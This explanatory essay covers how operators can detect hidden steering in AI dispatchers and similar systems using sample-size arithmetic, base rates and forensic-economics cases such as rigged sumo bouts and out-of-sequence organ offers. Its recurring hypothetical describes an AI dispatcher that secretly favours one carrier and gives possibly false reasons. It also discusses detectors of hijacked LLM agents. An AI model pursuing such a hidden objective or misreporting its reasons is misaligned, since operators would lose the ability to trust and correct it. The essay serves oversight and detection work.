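# Detecting hidden steering in AI-run logistics, trading and allocation systems from small statistical irregularities

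## What hidden steering is and how a statistical test could notice it

Hidden steering is a consistent lean in an automated system's decisions toward a goal that the people running the system did not set and do not know about. Suppose a freight company, the operator, uses an AI dispatcher to assign loads to two carriers, A and B, and has told it to minimize delivery cost. The carriers charge the same rates, cover the same routes and arrive late equally often, so either is a fine choice for any load. The dispatcher gives A 51 of every 100 loads. Someone who read through a month of assignments would find each one sensible, even though A was getting business that an even-handed dispatcher would have given to B.

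The dispatcher's *stated objective*, the goal the operator gave it, is the lowest delivery cost. "Send business to A" is a *hidden objective* if it shapes the dispatcher's choices and the operator neither set it nor knows about it. Someone may have planted it, or training may have produced it by accident, but the arithmetic below is the same either way. *Steering* is the resulting bias in the dispatcher's choices. To detect it, the operator needs a *baseline*, which is what the decisions would look like without steering. Here, the baseline is half the loads each. The *effect size* is the distance from the baseline, here one percentage point. The *noise* is the ordinary variation when nothing is wrong. For example, a dispatcher that in effect tosses a fair coin might give A 47 of one hundred loads and 54 of the next hundred.

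This baseline is unusually easy to get. Real carriers differ in price and reliability, so the operator has to estimate what an unsteered dispatcher would have done, and the estimate may be off by more than the lean being tested for. Some real cases do have a clean baseline, such as the dates of stock option grants to executives. Companies usually set the option's purchase price at the share's closing price around the grant date, so a grant is worth more if it is dated to a day when the share price was low. A typical month has 21 trading days, so randomly dated grants should fall on the day with the month's lowest share price 4.8% of the time. *Forensic Finance* (Ritter, 2008) cites a count by the economists Randall Heron and Erik Lie in which the figure was 13.0% before late August 2002. The effect size is 8.2 points, and the economists found it without access to any company's files.

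### What else makes a dispatcher lean

A's 51% share could have several causes besides a hidden objective, and they behave differently as data accumulate.

Random error is the easiest to deal with. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) sent AI shopping agents into a mock online store and shuffled the positions of the products. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it in about 9% of trials. A dispatcher with that fault would waste money, but if its errors affected both carriers equally, it would favor neither, and A's share would approach one half as the number of loads grew.

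Other innocent faults never average out. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o, by then an old model, recommend one of two closely matched products, one of which carried a sales line and often a higher price. They balanced the order of presentation, so a model unaffected by order would have chosen the first-listed product half the time. GPT-4o chose it in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the sales line had little effect. If a dispatcher with this bias chose from an alphabetical list of carriers, about 680 loads would be enough to detect the bias, by the formula derived below, but the operator would have found an effect of alphabetical order rather than hidden steering.

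The obvious check is a paired test, which runs the same load twice and changes only the order of the names. The two orderings need separate counts because, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, a model that *always* takes the first option scores exactly 50% when the order is balanced and the results are pooled, just as a model with no preference would.

Drift is a change over time in the system or its surroundings that alters its decisions without anyone intending it. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row. A dispatcher could likewise start favoring A on the day its supplier ships an update. Allouah and colleagues also found that telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. So if a system still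 favors one option after being told to be fair, that doesn't prove it has a hidden objective, because the preference may be a habit.

An inherited data bias comes from the system's training examples. The company's human planners may have preferred A for years because one of them knew A's manager, and the dispatcher copied the pattern. In that case the dispatcher has no goal of benefiting A, and the difference could show up when circumstances change. A copied habit should follow the old routes and seasons, whereas a system trying to raise A's revenue should favor A most where A gains most.

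When the objective is badly written, the lean comes from the operator's own instructions. If the cost formula includes B's fuel surcharge but omits A's waiting fees, a dispatcher that prefers A is doing what the operator asked. This is the only innocent cause that the operator can confirm by calculation alone. The operator recomputes the costs from the formula and checks whether they produce the lean.

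Counting loads rules out random error but doesn't separate the remaining explanations. A larger count only makes the operator more certain that some effect exists.

### How many loads the test needs

Write $p$ for A's baseline share, $\delta$ for the effect size and $n$ for the number of loads. With a fair dispatcher, A's share over $n$ loads scatters around $p$ with a standard deviation (the typical size of the noise) of

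$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 100 loads and $p = 0.5$ comes to 5 percentage points. The operator picks a threshold and raises an alarm if A's share exceeds it. Two error rates follow from that choice. The *false alarm rate* $\alpha$ is the chance that a fair dispatcher crosses the threshold anyway. The *detection probability* is the chance that a dispatcher with steering of a given size crosses it; statisticians call this power and write it $1-\beta$.

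Say the operator will accept a 5% false alarm rate. On the bell curve that describes the noise, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center, so the threshold goes there, at $z_\alpha = 1.645$. Say the operator also wants a 95% detection probability. Then the steered dispatcher's true share has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold ($z_\beta = 1.645$), so that only 5% of its outcomes fall short. The effect size must span both distances:

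$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of loads:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The number of decisions needed is the squared sum of the two safety margins, multiplied by the variability of a single decision and divided by the square of the bias. With the values above, the numerator is $3.29^2 \times 0.25$, or about 2.7. To detect a shift from 50% to 60% with the alarm set at 55%, the operator needs about 270 loads. The last column of the table assumes a dispatcher that handles 500 loads a day.

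| A's true share | Effect size | Loads needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 270 | half a day |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,080 | 2 days |
| 51% | 1 point | 27,000 | 54 days |
| 50.1% | 0.1 point | 2.7 million | 15 years |

Between the first two rows, the bias halves and the data requirement quadruples, because A's surplus over an even split grows in proportion to the number of loads, $n$, while the noise grows only with the square root of $n$. At a 51% share, A's surplus after 100 loads is one load, too small to notice against noise of about 5 loads. After 10,000 loads, the surplus is 100 and the noise is 50. The ratio of surplus to noise therefore also grows with the square root of $n$. Halving the bias halves that ratio, and the operator needs four times as many loads to restore it.

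The formula takes a shortcut, which is to assume that the steered dispatcher's share is exactly as noisy as the fair one's. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the version without the shortcut, where $p_0$ is the baseline and $p_1$ the shifted share:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

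The short formula and the fuller version give similar results for rates near one half. For the 60% case, the fuller version gives 265 loads. The results differ more for rare events and big shifts. In the handbook's worked example, a manager whose production line normally makes 10% defective items wants a 90% chance of noticing a rise to 20%, and needs 102 items. The short formula gives 77. For the stock options, with the dispatcher's error rates, the fuller version gives about 120 grants and the short one gives 72.

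Two further assumptions flatter the operator. The figures above suppose that A is already the suspect. An operator who would be equally worried by a lean toward B has to divide the 5% between both ends of the curve, and the 60% case then takes about 325 loads. They also suppose that every load is a fresh decision. If the dispatcher awards loads in blocks of ten, 27,000 loads amount to 2,700 decisions, which is far too few to find a one-point lean. (Other limits on detection set in at small effect sizes, and checking decisions by hand has an arithmetic of its own.)

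### Why most alarms can be false

Now suppose an auditor tests 100,000 systems instead of one dispatcher, and 1 in 1,000 is steered. That proportion is the *base rate*. The test has a 90% detection probability and a 1% false alarm rate, so it catches 90 of the 100 steered systems. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 unsteered systems, which adds 999 false alarms. Of the 1,089 alarms in total, 90, or about 8%, come from steered systems.

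In general, with base rate $\pi$ and detection probability $D$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Nobody knows the base rate of hidden objectives in working dispatch systems, so the 8% is only an illustration. But the formula shows that the share of correct alarms depends heavily on $\pi$. If the auditor has grounds to think that 1 in 10 of the systems is steered, 91% of alarms from the same test, with the same error rates, are correct. An alarm about a system that someone already had reason to suspect is therefore far more likely to be correct than one from a blanket sweep.

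Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied software that reads AI agents' activity logs and flags agents that an outsider's planted instructions have taken over. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal cases, surely far more than an ordinary company sees. One of their own detectors did respectably on the usual measure, scoring a hijacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. The share of correct alarms ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard cases.

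*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) has a similar result for a detector of failed agent runs. On test data where 87% of the runs had failed, at least 97% of its flags were correct. At a 10% false alarm rate, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, which in the dispatcher example takes surprisingly few extra loads. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1 in 10,000 raises $z_\alpha$ from 1.645 to 3.72. The 60% case then needs about 720 loads instead of 270, and if 1 system in 1,000 is steered, about 90% of alarms would be correct.

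This arithmetic covers only false alarms caused by chance. A dispatcher that favors one option because of alphabetical order, or because of a missing waiting fee, will cross any threshold given enough loads. If such systems outnumber the steered ones, as seems likely, most alarms will have an innocent explanation however strict the test is.

### Screens, proof and forensic economics

A *screen* is a statistical test that takes little effort to run and picks out what to investigate. Competition authorities have long used screens to look for cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices or share out contracts. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), authorities mostly use screens to open or rank cases, and a screen suffices as proof only in rare exceptions. Prices that move together may result from a secret agreement, coincidence, or firms quietly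 watching one another, which is legal in most countries.

In 2006, the Korean Fair Trade Commission launched a system for scoring public tenders, but it gave so many of them high scores that choosing which to investigate became a problem. The commission finished overhauling the system in 2018. Of the 16 cases that it investigated and sanctioned with the system's help up to 2021, 13 date from 2018 or later.

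The wider study of hidden behavior through data is called forensic economics. (Lawyers also use the term for economists' work in court cases; see Broulík (2020), *What Is Forensic Economics?*) *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveyed the field's early, scattered research on teachers who cheat on their pupils' exams, road builders who skimp on materials, and surgeons who perform unnecessary heart operations. A typical study, summarized on Dartmouth's page *Eric Zitzewitz*, compared the snowfall that ski resorts report with the readings of government weather stations. The resorts reported more snow, and the gap widened at weekends, especially at resorts within driving distance of a big city. *What is Forensic Finance?* (Griffin and Kruger, 2024) updated the financial half of the field, from cryptocurrency trading to loan fraud. It describes a recurring tradeoff in which a narrow test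 can isolate a pattern with no other plausible explanation but tends to understate how much misconduct there is.

Griffin and Kruger also explain why convincing statistics often lead to no enforcement. Researchers show that something is very probably happening across many firms and years, while investigators usually start from one event they can prove with certainty. This gap is unusually wide for the dispatcher. Of the 51 loads in every 100 that went to A, one is extra, and there may be no fact about which one. The operator can therefore be sure that the dispatcher favors A without being able to identify any particular load that was steered.

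In the stock option affair, a change in the rules and a later confession helped establish why so many grants fell on days when the stock was cheap. Companies could have produced the same excess honestly by granting options just before announcing good news. In August 2002, a new US law began requiring executives to report a grant within two business days, which left little time to pick a favorable date in hindsight. The share of grants on the month's cheapest day fell from 13.0% to 8.2%, and, as Ritter recounts, the suspicious price pattern nearly vanished at companies that reported on time but persisted at those that reported late. Granting options before good news would not explain that difference. Apple later admitted that it had chosen many grant dates retroactively and that some of the documents recording the board's approval were fabricated.

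An operator can make a comparison of that kind without waiting for a new law. It can rename carrier A in the dispatcher's data, move it down the list, leave its prices and record unchanged, and count the loads again. If the dispatcher now favors whichever carrier is at the top of the list, the cause is the ordering. If the lean disappears with the old name, the dispatcher was responding to A's identity, though this might still be a habit learned from the old planners. If the dispatcher still favors A under the new name, the operator should look next at the prices and the cost formula, and then at who gains from the loads.

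## Rigged sumo matches: looking where a hidden goal would pay

An operator who asks who gains also learns which decisions to count, and that can make a weak test strong. A well-known example comes from professional sumo wrestling in Japan. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, the economists Duggan and Levitt (2002) worked out which bouts a wrestler would most want to fix, then checked whether the results of those bouts differed from the rest.

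### Why the eighth win is worth buying

An elite sumo tournament has 66 wrestlers, who each fight 15 bouts, one a day. Their results determine their rank, which determines their pay. Each extra win moves a wrestler up about three places, except the eighth, which is worth about 11 because it secures a winning record and guarantees promotion.

Duggan and Levitt put the value of one place in the rankings at roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses (7–7) has about $33,000 a year at stake. An opponent who already has eight wins gives up about $9,000 by losing to him. Any payment between those two sums leaves both men better off.

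The data cover almost every elite bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts. If each bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%.

*Do Sumo Wrestlers cheat?* (Kung, 2014), a set of lecture slides on the same period, gives the win rates behind that gap. On the last day, wrestlers at 7–7 were expected to win 48.7% of their matches against opponents at 8–6, but they won 79.6%. Against opponents at 9–5, they were expected to win 47.2% and won 73.4%.

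Duggan and Levitt's own estimate covers all last-day bouts in which only one of the two men needed a win to reach eight. The man who needed the win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, with a standard error (the typical size of the noise in an estimate) of about 2 points. For earlier days, they looked at wrestlers who could still either reach eight wins or fall short. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear excess on day 11.

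A rough calculation turns the excess into a number of rigged bouts. Suppose the man who needs the win gets it in every rigged bout and in half of the fair ones. If a share $r$ of the bouts is rigged, his win rate is

$$w = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r), \quad\text{so}\quad r = 2w - 1$$

A win rate of 75% then means that half of these bouts were rigged. This is an upper estimate because it attributes all the excess wins to rigging.

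### What an average over all bouts would have missed

Every bout has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate across all wrestlers is 50% however many bouts are rigged.

Looking at one wrestler's whole record would hardly help. An average wrestler reaches the last day at 7–7 in about one tournament in five. A 25-percentage-point advantage on those days adds about 0.05 wins per tournament, which raises his overall win rate from 50% to 50.35%. Detecting that increase would take about 220,000 of his bouts, by the formula used for the dispatcher with the same error rates, but no wrestler in the data had more than 990. If he threw as many bouts for others as they threw for him, the increase would disappear.

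In the last-day bouts at 7–7, the same rigging is a shift of 25 points, and about 40 bouts are enough.

### Rigging or extra effort?

A wrestler who badly needs a win may try harder, which would also raise his win rate at 7–7 and matter most on the last day. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that rigging should produce but extra effort should not.

The most telling evidence is what happened when the same two men next met. A wrestler who had been on the margin of an eighth win had a win rate about 7 percentage points lower than expected in the next bout against that opponent, and by the meeting after that his results were back to normal. The drop came from the men who had won the crucial bout. Their win rate was about 10 percentage points lower than in the surrounding meetings with the same opponent, whereas men who had lost the crucial bout did about as well as before. Repaying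 a debt would explain this pattern, but extra effort in the crucial bout would not. The later losses offset only about two-thirds of the excess wins, so if the bouts were rigged, wrestlers probably compensated some opponents in another way. Cash payments were rumored, but Duggan and Levitt had no evidence of them.

The results also varied between stables, the houses where wrestlers live and train. (Men from the same stable never fight each other.) A wrestler who needed a win was more likely to get it if wrestlers from either stable who needed a win did unusually well in other bouts between the same two stables. His chance of winning rose by about 3 points for every 10 points of success in those other bouts. If effort were the cause, this relationship should be absent or negative, because a stable whose men do better when a bout matters should also be harder to beat when the other side needs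 the win. Duggan and Levitt read the result as a sign of agreements between stables, and effort alone seems unlikely to explain it.

Press attention gives weaker evidence. Former wrestlers made public accusations of rigging in 1996 and again around the turn of 2000, and three tournaments in the data fell in those periods. In ordinary tournaments, the excess during the last three days was 12 to 16 points. In these three, it was between −6 and +1, depending on the version of the analysis. A wrestler at 7–7 needs his eighth win just as much when reporters are watching, so if extra effort caused the excess, it should have appeared in these tournaments too. But there were only three of them, and in one of the three versions of the analysis the drop could be due to chance. The test also can't rule out that opponents who already had eight wins normally relaxed, without any deal, and fought properly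 when people were watching. The rematches count against this explanation, because a wrestler wouldn't owe a favor to an opponent who had merely relaxed.

They also found that the excess disappeared when the opponent was in the running for a tournament prize. This fits both explanations, because such an opponent would refuse to throw the bout and would also fight harder.

Two former wrestlers named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as refusing to rig matches. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met and one needed the win, his win rate was 26 percentage points higher than usual. When either man was on the clean list, the excess was between −3 and +4 points and never distinguishable from zero. The clean wrestlers wanted promotion too, so this suggests that extra effort explains little of the excess. The evidence is weaker if the two former wrestlers based their lists partly on the same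 match results, which they may have done.

More evidence on effort comes from wrestlers too junior to appear in that study. *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, by Hori and Iwamoto, extends the data to July 2012 and to the trainees below the elite ranks, who fight seven bouts per tournament and get a similar jump in rank from the fourth win. Trainees who needed that win in their last bout showed no excess (−0.3 points up to 2000 and 2.0 points after, each with a standard error of about 4). Hori and Iwamoto attribute this to trainees having little money to buy a win and seldom meeting the same opponent in the next tournament, when they could lose in return. Effort requires neither money nor a rematch, so if it caused the excess among elite wrestlers, trainees should show one too. But promotion is worth less to a trainee, so he may have less reason to try hard for it.

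Together, these tests make effort a very poor explanation for the whole excess, though it could account for a few percentage points. They don't show whether the wrestlers made explicit deals. The same pattern of rematches would appear if wrestlers let a struggling colleague win and he later repaid them out of gratitude. Duggan and Levitt thought such altruism unlikely because it would cost a wrestler roughly $10,000 a bout.

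### The 2011 scandal and the later data

According to Hori and Iwamoto, Japan's sumo world ignored the study, and as late as November 2010 a court upheld an order for a magazine publisher to pay damages over a report of match-rigging. Proof came three months later, when police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages about fixed bouts on wrestlers' phones. RNZ (2011) reported that at least 14 wrestlers were accused, three admitted fixing fights and trading wins, and the authorities called off the spring tournament. In April the Japan Sumo Association, which had long denied that match-fixing existed, disciplined 21 wrestlers and two stable masters, according to The Japan Times' *sumo must clean up its act* (2011).

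The messages proved that wrestlers traded wins shortly before 2011, but they are not direct evidence about the 1990s, the years that Duggan and Levitt studied. Hori and Iwamoto helped connect the two by showing that the statistical pattern was strongest among the wrestlers the association later punished. In bouts between March 2000 and January 2011, the excess in the last three days of a tournament was 4.5 points when neither wrestler was later punished, about 12 when one was, and about 20 when both were.

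The figures for each day exclude the top-ranked wrestlers, who are rarely at risk of finishing with fewer than eight wins. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often than expected a wrestler won when he needed the win.

| Day | Jan 1989 to Jan 2000 | Mar 2000 to Jan 2011 | May 2011 to Jul 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| 14 | 16.9 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| 13 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
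| 12 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 11 | 5.7 | 4.6 | −0.1 |

The excess fell by more than half after 2000, and nobody has settled why. Hori and Iwamoto are not convinced by Dietl, Lang and Werner's earlier explanation that the eighth win began to earn wrestlers a smaller jump in rank.

After the scandal, none of the figures is distinguishable from zero. Hori and Iwamoto conclude that statistically detectable rigging had almost disappeared, though they allow that wrestlers may have become better at hiding it. But the evidence that rigging disappeared is thin. The last column covers eight tournaments, and the day 15 estimate of 6.8 points has a standard error of 7.4, so rigging could have continued at the previous decade's level without being detected.

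The rematch test worked less well than the win rates. Up to 2000, a wrestler who had won a bout he needed to win did 14.5 points worse against the same opponent in the next tournament. After 2000 the figure was 3 points, which could be chance, and it was the same for wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout. Wrestlers later admitted to trading wins in those later years, so a failed follow-up prediction doesn't rule out cheating, even though a successful one is good evidence against an innocent explanation.

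A pattern in a group also doesn't prove that any one member took part. The wrestler Sokokurai denied fixing matches and refused to retire, so the association fired him. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that the Tokyo District Court ruled the dismissal invalid because it found no conclusive evidence of misconduct. Win rates could not have provided that evidence, because even if half of all last-day bouts fought by wrestlers at 7–7 were rigged, a third of those wrestlers' wins in them would still be honest.

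### Testing only the decisions where someone gains

An operator can use the same method without knowing whether its system has a hidden objective. The operator first lists the parties who could gain from a skewed decision, such as suppliers, customers, the system's vendor or a member of staff. For each party, it looks for decisions where a small favor brings an unusually large gain, as happens at thresholds, deadlines and cut-offs for promotion. It writes down which way the system would lean if it were serving that party, then tests only those decisions.

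The idea is older than forensic economics. Duggan and Levitt trace it to 1846, when the statistician Quetelet noticed that the recorded heights of French conscripts included too few men just above the army's minimum of 1.57 meters and too many just below it.

Each extra suspect tested raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs 20 separate tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To hold the overall rate at 5%, the operator can run each test at 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% then takes about 500 decisions per test instead of 270. That increase is manageable, but it is a reason to choose the suspects before looking at the data. The method also misses any beneficiary who isn't on the list. When every favor is worth the same, there is no jump in value to look for, so the method doesn't narrow the search.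 As the trainees show, a jump is also not enough unless someone can act on it.

Suppose the dispatcher's operator pays carrier A a bonus in any month in which A hauls 7,500 loads, half of the month's 15,000. On most days an extra load earns A only the usual fee, but if A is slightly short on the last day, a few extra loads earn it the whole bonus. A dispatcher with the hidden objective of raising A's revenue might then give A 300 of that day's 500 loads instead of 250. Even if this happened every month, it would raise A's overall share by only a third of a percentage point, and the operator would need about 16 months of loads to detect it. If the operator counts only the last days on which the bonus is within reach, one day has enough loads, and a second would guard against a one-off cause such as a breakdown at B. The operator should compare these days with month-ends when A had already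 earned the bonus or could no longer reach it, since a regular shortage of B's trucks would raise A's share on those days too. The stated objective can't explain the lean toward A, because a dispatcher that minimizes cost would keep A below the threshold to avoid the bonus. (It could explain the lean if passing 7,500 loads earned the operator a discount.) The operator can then test two further predictions, that the lean stops once A has its 7,500 loads and that it moves with the threshold if a new contract raises it to 8,000.

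## Organ transplants offered out of order: testing the excuse in aggregate

In the United States, the organizations that distribute donated organs must give a reason when they skip patients on the waiting list. They usually say the organ would otherwise have gone to waste. Outsiders can test that claim across thousands of cases, even when they can't dispute it in any single one.

When a donor dies, a computer ranks the compatible patients for each organ. For kidneys, the ranking depends mainly on waiting time, with priority for children, for people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and for those nearby. One of 55 nonprofit *organ procurement organizations* then offers the organ to each patient's surgeon in turn until one accepts. According to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, one transplanted kidney in four goes through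 at least 73 candidates before it is accepted, and a kidney deteriorates while on ice.

An organization that fears running out of time may abandon the list and make an *open offer*, which lets a hospital of its choice give the organ to any patient there. It then enters a code for the patients it skipped, most often one that means "expedited placement attempt".

A reviewer has little evidence for judging a single such case, because nobody knows whether the next surgeon on the list would have accepted the organ. A February 2025 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), found that the national oversight committee closed more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed without action, usually because it concluded that the organ had been at risk.

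### How a rare exception became routine

About 1 in 45 transplanted organs went to patients out of order in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 did in 2024, according to He, Thomas and Reed (2026) in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. For kidneys alone, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 out-of-order transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Organizations also started skipping patients much earlier in the list, with the median starting position falling from 466th to 29th.

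How often organs are offered out of order varies widely between organizations that work under the same rules. A conference study of livers, reported by ConsultantLive, found rates from 3.5% to 40.2%, with 15 of 57 organizations responsible for half the cases. Regional differences in organ quality seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

The Times found that open offers tended to benefit healthier patients. About 80% of donated hearts in recent years went to people sick enough to be in hospital, but fewer than 40% did when organizations skipped the list. White patients made up 39% of the waiting list and received 46% of all transplants in 2024, but 50% of those done out of order.

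Hospitals gained too. Lifebanc, the organization for northeast Ohio, placed more than a third of its organs out of order and sent more of those to the Cleveland Clinic than to all other hospitals combined. Lifebanc's chief executive said that organizations bypass patients to reach hospitals more likely to say yes. But another nearby center, University Hospitals, accepted organs at a higher rate than the Cleveland Clinic. (Lifebanc replied that it makes out-of-order offers to University Hospitals as well, and the Cleveland Clinic said it did not control allocation.)

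### Turning the excuse into a prediction

If skipping saves organs, organizations that skip more should discard fewer, other things equal. Suppose an organization places a share $K$ of the kidneys it recovers out of order, and a share $s$ of those skips saves a kidney that would otherwise have gone unused. Write $q$ for the share of kidneys that would go unused if the organization never skipped anyone. The share it actually discards is then

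$$D = q - sK$$

If every skip saves a kidney that would otherwise have been discarded, $s = 1$, and an organization that skips for 10 percentage points more of its kidneys should have a discard rate 10 points lower. If no skip does, $s = 0$ and skipping doesn't affect the discard rate.

But $q$ differs between organizations. Suppose half of all skips save a kidney. One organization recovers mostly good kidneys, with $q$ at 25%, and skips for 5% of them, so it discards 22.5%. Another recovers many kidneys from older and sicker donors, with $q$ at 40%, and skips for 20%, so it discards 30%. Someone comparing only the skip and discard rates would conclude that skipping causes waste, although it saved one kidney in ten at the second organization.

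The national trend has the same problem. *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from the procurement organizations' own association, AOPO, reports that 9,266 kidneys were recovered but not transplanted in 2024, up 83% in five years. Waste therefore rose along with skipping, but this doesn't refute the excuse. Federal regulators had begun to grade the organizations on how many organs they recovered and placed, so they recovered more marginal ones, which would raise both numbers. A new allocation system in 2021 also increased the number of offers per kidney. Critics can therefore claim only that the trend doesn't support the excuse. According to the Times, a group of doctors and researchers whom the transplant system asked to study the question also found no evidence that skipping reduced waste.

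### Were the skipped kidneys hard to place?

The organizations say they skip patients only for lower-quality organs that surgeons have repeatedly refused. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, provide the best evidence for this claim. They trained a model on 19,695 donors to predict whether all of a donor's recovered kidneys would go unused, using medical data and the refusals received by the time surgeons cut off the organs' blood supply. They tested it on 6,090 later donors. The average predicted risk was 0.22 for donors whose kidneys all went in order, 0.40 where at least one went out of order, and 0.72 where none was used. The same pattern appeared among donors with similar official quality scores.

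So the skipped kidneys were harder to place on average. The predictions are better for ranking donors than for measuring risk, since they average 0.36 across the later donors, but only 23% of those donors had kidneys that went unused. Many of the skips could still have had nothing to do with quality. The Times found that 37% of the kidneys placed out of order in 2024 had above-average scores.

Yu and colleagues controlled for quality differently, by looking at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. The two kidneys come from the same body, so the donor's age and illnesses can't explain why the organization treated them differently.

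The kidney that was offered in order went to a patient at a median position of 9th on the list. By 2024, organizations typically started skipping patients for the donor's other kidney at position 28, after offers to about ten hospitals. Only 15% of the out-of-order kidneys that year went to the hospital that had just accepted the first kidney, though an organization in a hurry might be expected to call that hospital. Over the whole period, the out-of-order kidneys traveled farther than their pairs (a median of 164 nautical miles against 122) and spent longer on ice (24.1 hours against 19.4). Among recipients who had been on dialysis, those who got the out-of-order kidneys had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, against 4.7 for the others. Recipients of the out-of-order kidneys were also more likely to have private insurance and less likely to be Black. Survival did not differ significantly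 between the two groups.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the donor's organs were unwanted, but the comparison has gaps. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may not want to take the same risk twice. The data also omit injuries and unusual anatomy that affect only one kidney. Such differences may matter, since 58% of the skipped kidneys were right kidneys, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were interchangeable. Surgeons tend to like right kidneys less because the vein is shorter. The extra hours on ice may also be partly a cause of the skipping rather than a result of it.

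A larger gap is that every kidney in these pairs was transplanted, so the pairs can't show how many second kidneys went to waste because an organization kept to the list. They can be used to test whether a kidney was hard to place, but not whether skipping patients on the list saved it.

The defense is also partly right about speed. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, argue that it is sometimes right to send an organ quickly to someone likely to accept it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a clinical article, presents the surgeons' argument that transplanting an older kidney locally is better than waiting for hours while distant hospitals refuse it. But Ashlagi and Roth object to leaving these decisions to discretion. They would have a computer re-rank the patients after each refusal, using what the refusal and the latest tests revealed about the organ, so that fast placements would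 follow a published rule.

### What happened when skipping fell

The government's response allowed a rough test in the other direction. In February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, said that organizations should not be allowed to ignore the list and ordered closer oversight. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national transplant network, cites government advice that the federal rule on avoiding waste gives procurement organizations no authority to make offers out of order. In August the government announced a public dashboard, which showed that 15.2% of organs were allocated out of order that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

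He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year after. The share of transplanted kidneys that had gone out of order fell from 20.2% to 16.8%. If each skip that no longer happened would have saved a kidney from going unused, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused should have risen by more than 2 percentage points. Instead, it fell from 30.3% to 28.0%.

This doesn't settle the matter, because too much else changed. The official quality score was revised just as the second year began. Organizations also recovered 4% fewer kidneys, and they may have left behind the ones least likely to be used. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) linked the wider fall in donations to the scrutiny.

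The breakdown by quality is more informative. Among kidneys with scores in the best fifth of the scale, skipping fell from 8.0% to 5.6%. If those skips had been saving kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused, non-use should have risen from about 3% to over 5%, but it stayed at 3%. Skipping did not fall among the worst kidneys, where the rescue argument is strongest. This comparison is also imperfect, because the revised score changed which kidneys belong in each group. Still, together with the 37% of skipped kidneys that scored above average, it suggests that the excuse is often true for poor kidneys but often false for good ones.

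HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the agency had built compliance reports for all 55 organizations, and officials were reviewing three draft proposals, including one for a standard fast route for hard-to-place kidneys. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that later in the year a Florida judge let a new federal rule for removing poorly performing organizations go ahead. The organizations blame this kind of pressure for the skipping.

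### Testing an automated system's reasons

All of this evidence concerns people who departed from a computed list, and none of it suggests that the ranking software favored anyone. But an automated allocator that can override its own ranking raises the same problem, and its operator has better ways to investigate.

Suppose the dispatcher ranks carriers by cost but may pass over the cheapest if it expects a late delivery. In one month it passes over carrier B, the cheapest, for 1,000 loads and gives them to carrier A, each time with the reason "B likely to be late". Nobody can disprove this for a load that B never carried. But the operator can pick 50 of the next such loads at random and send them with B anyway, a test that regulators could not ethically run with kidneys. If B is normally late with 5% of loads and the dispatcher estimated a 30% risk for these, about 15 of the 50 should arrive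 late. If only two or three do, the reason is false for the group. The dispatcher may just be bad at forecasting, but then it would probably misjudge A too, so the operator should run the same test on loads where it passed over A.

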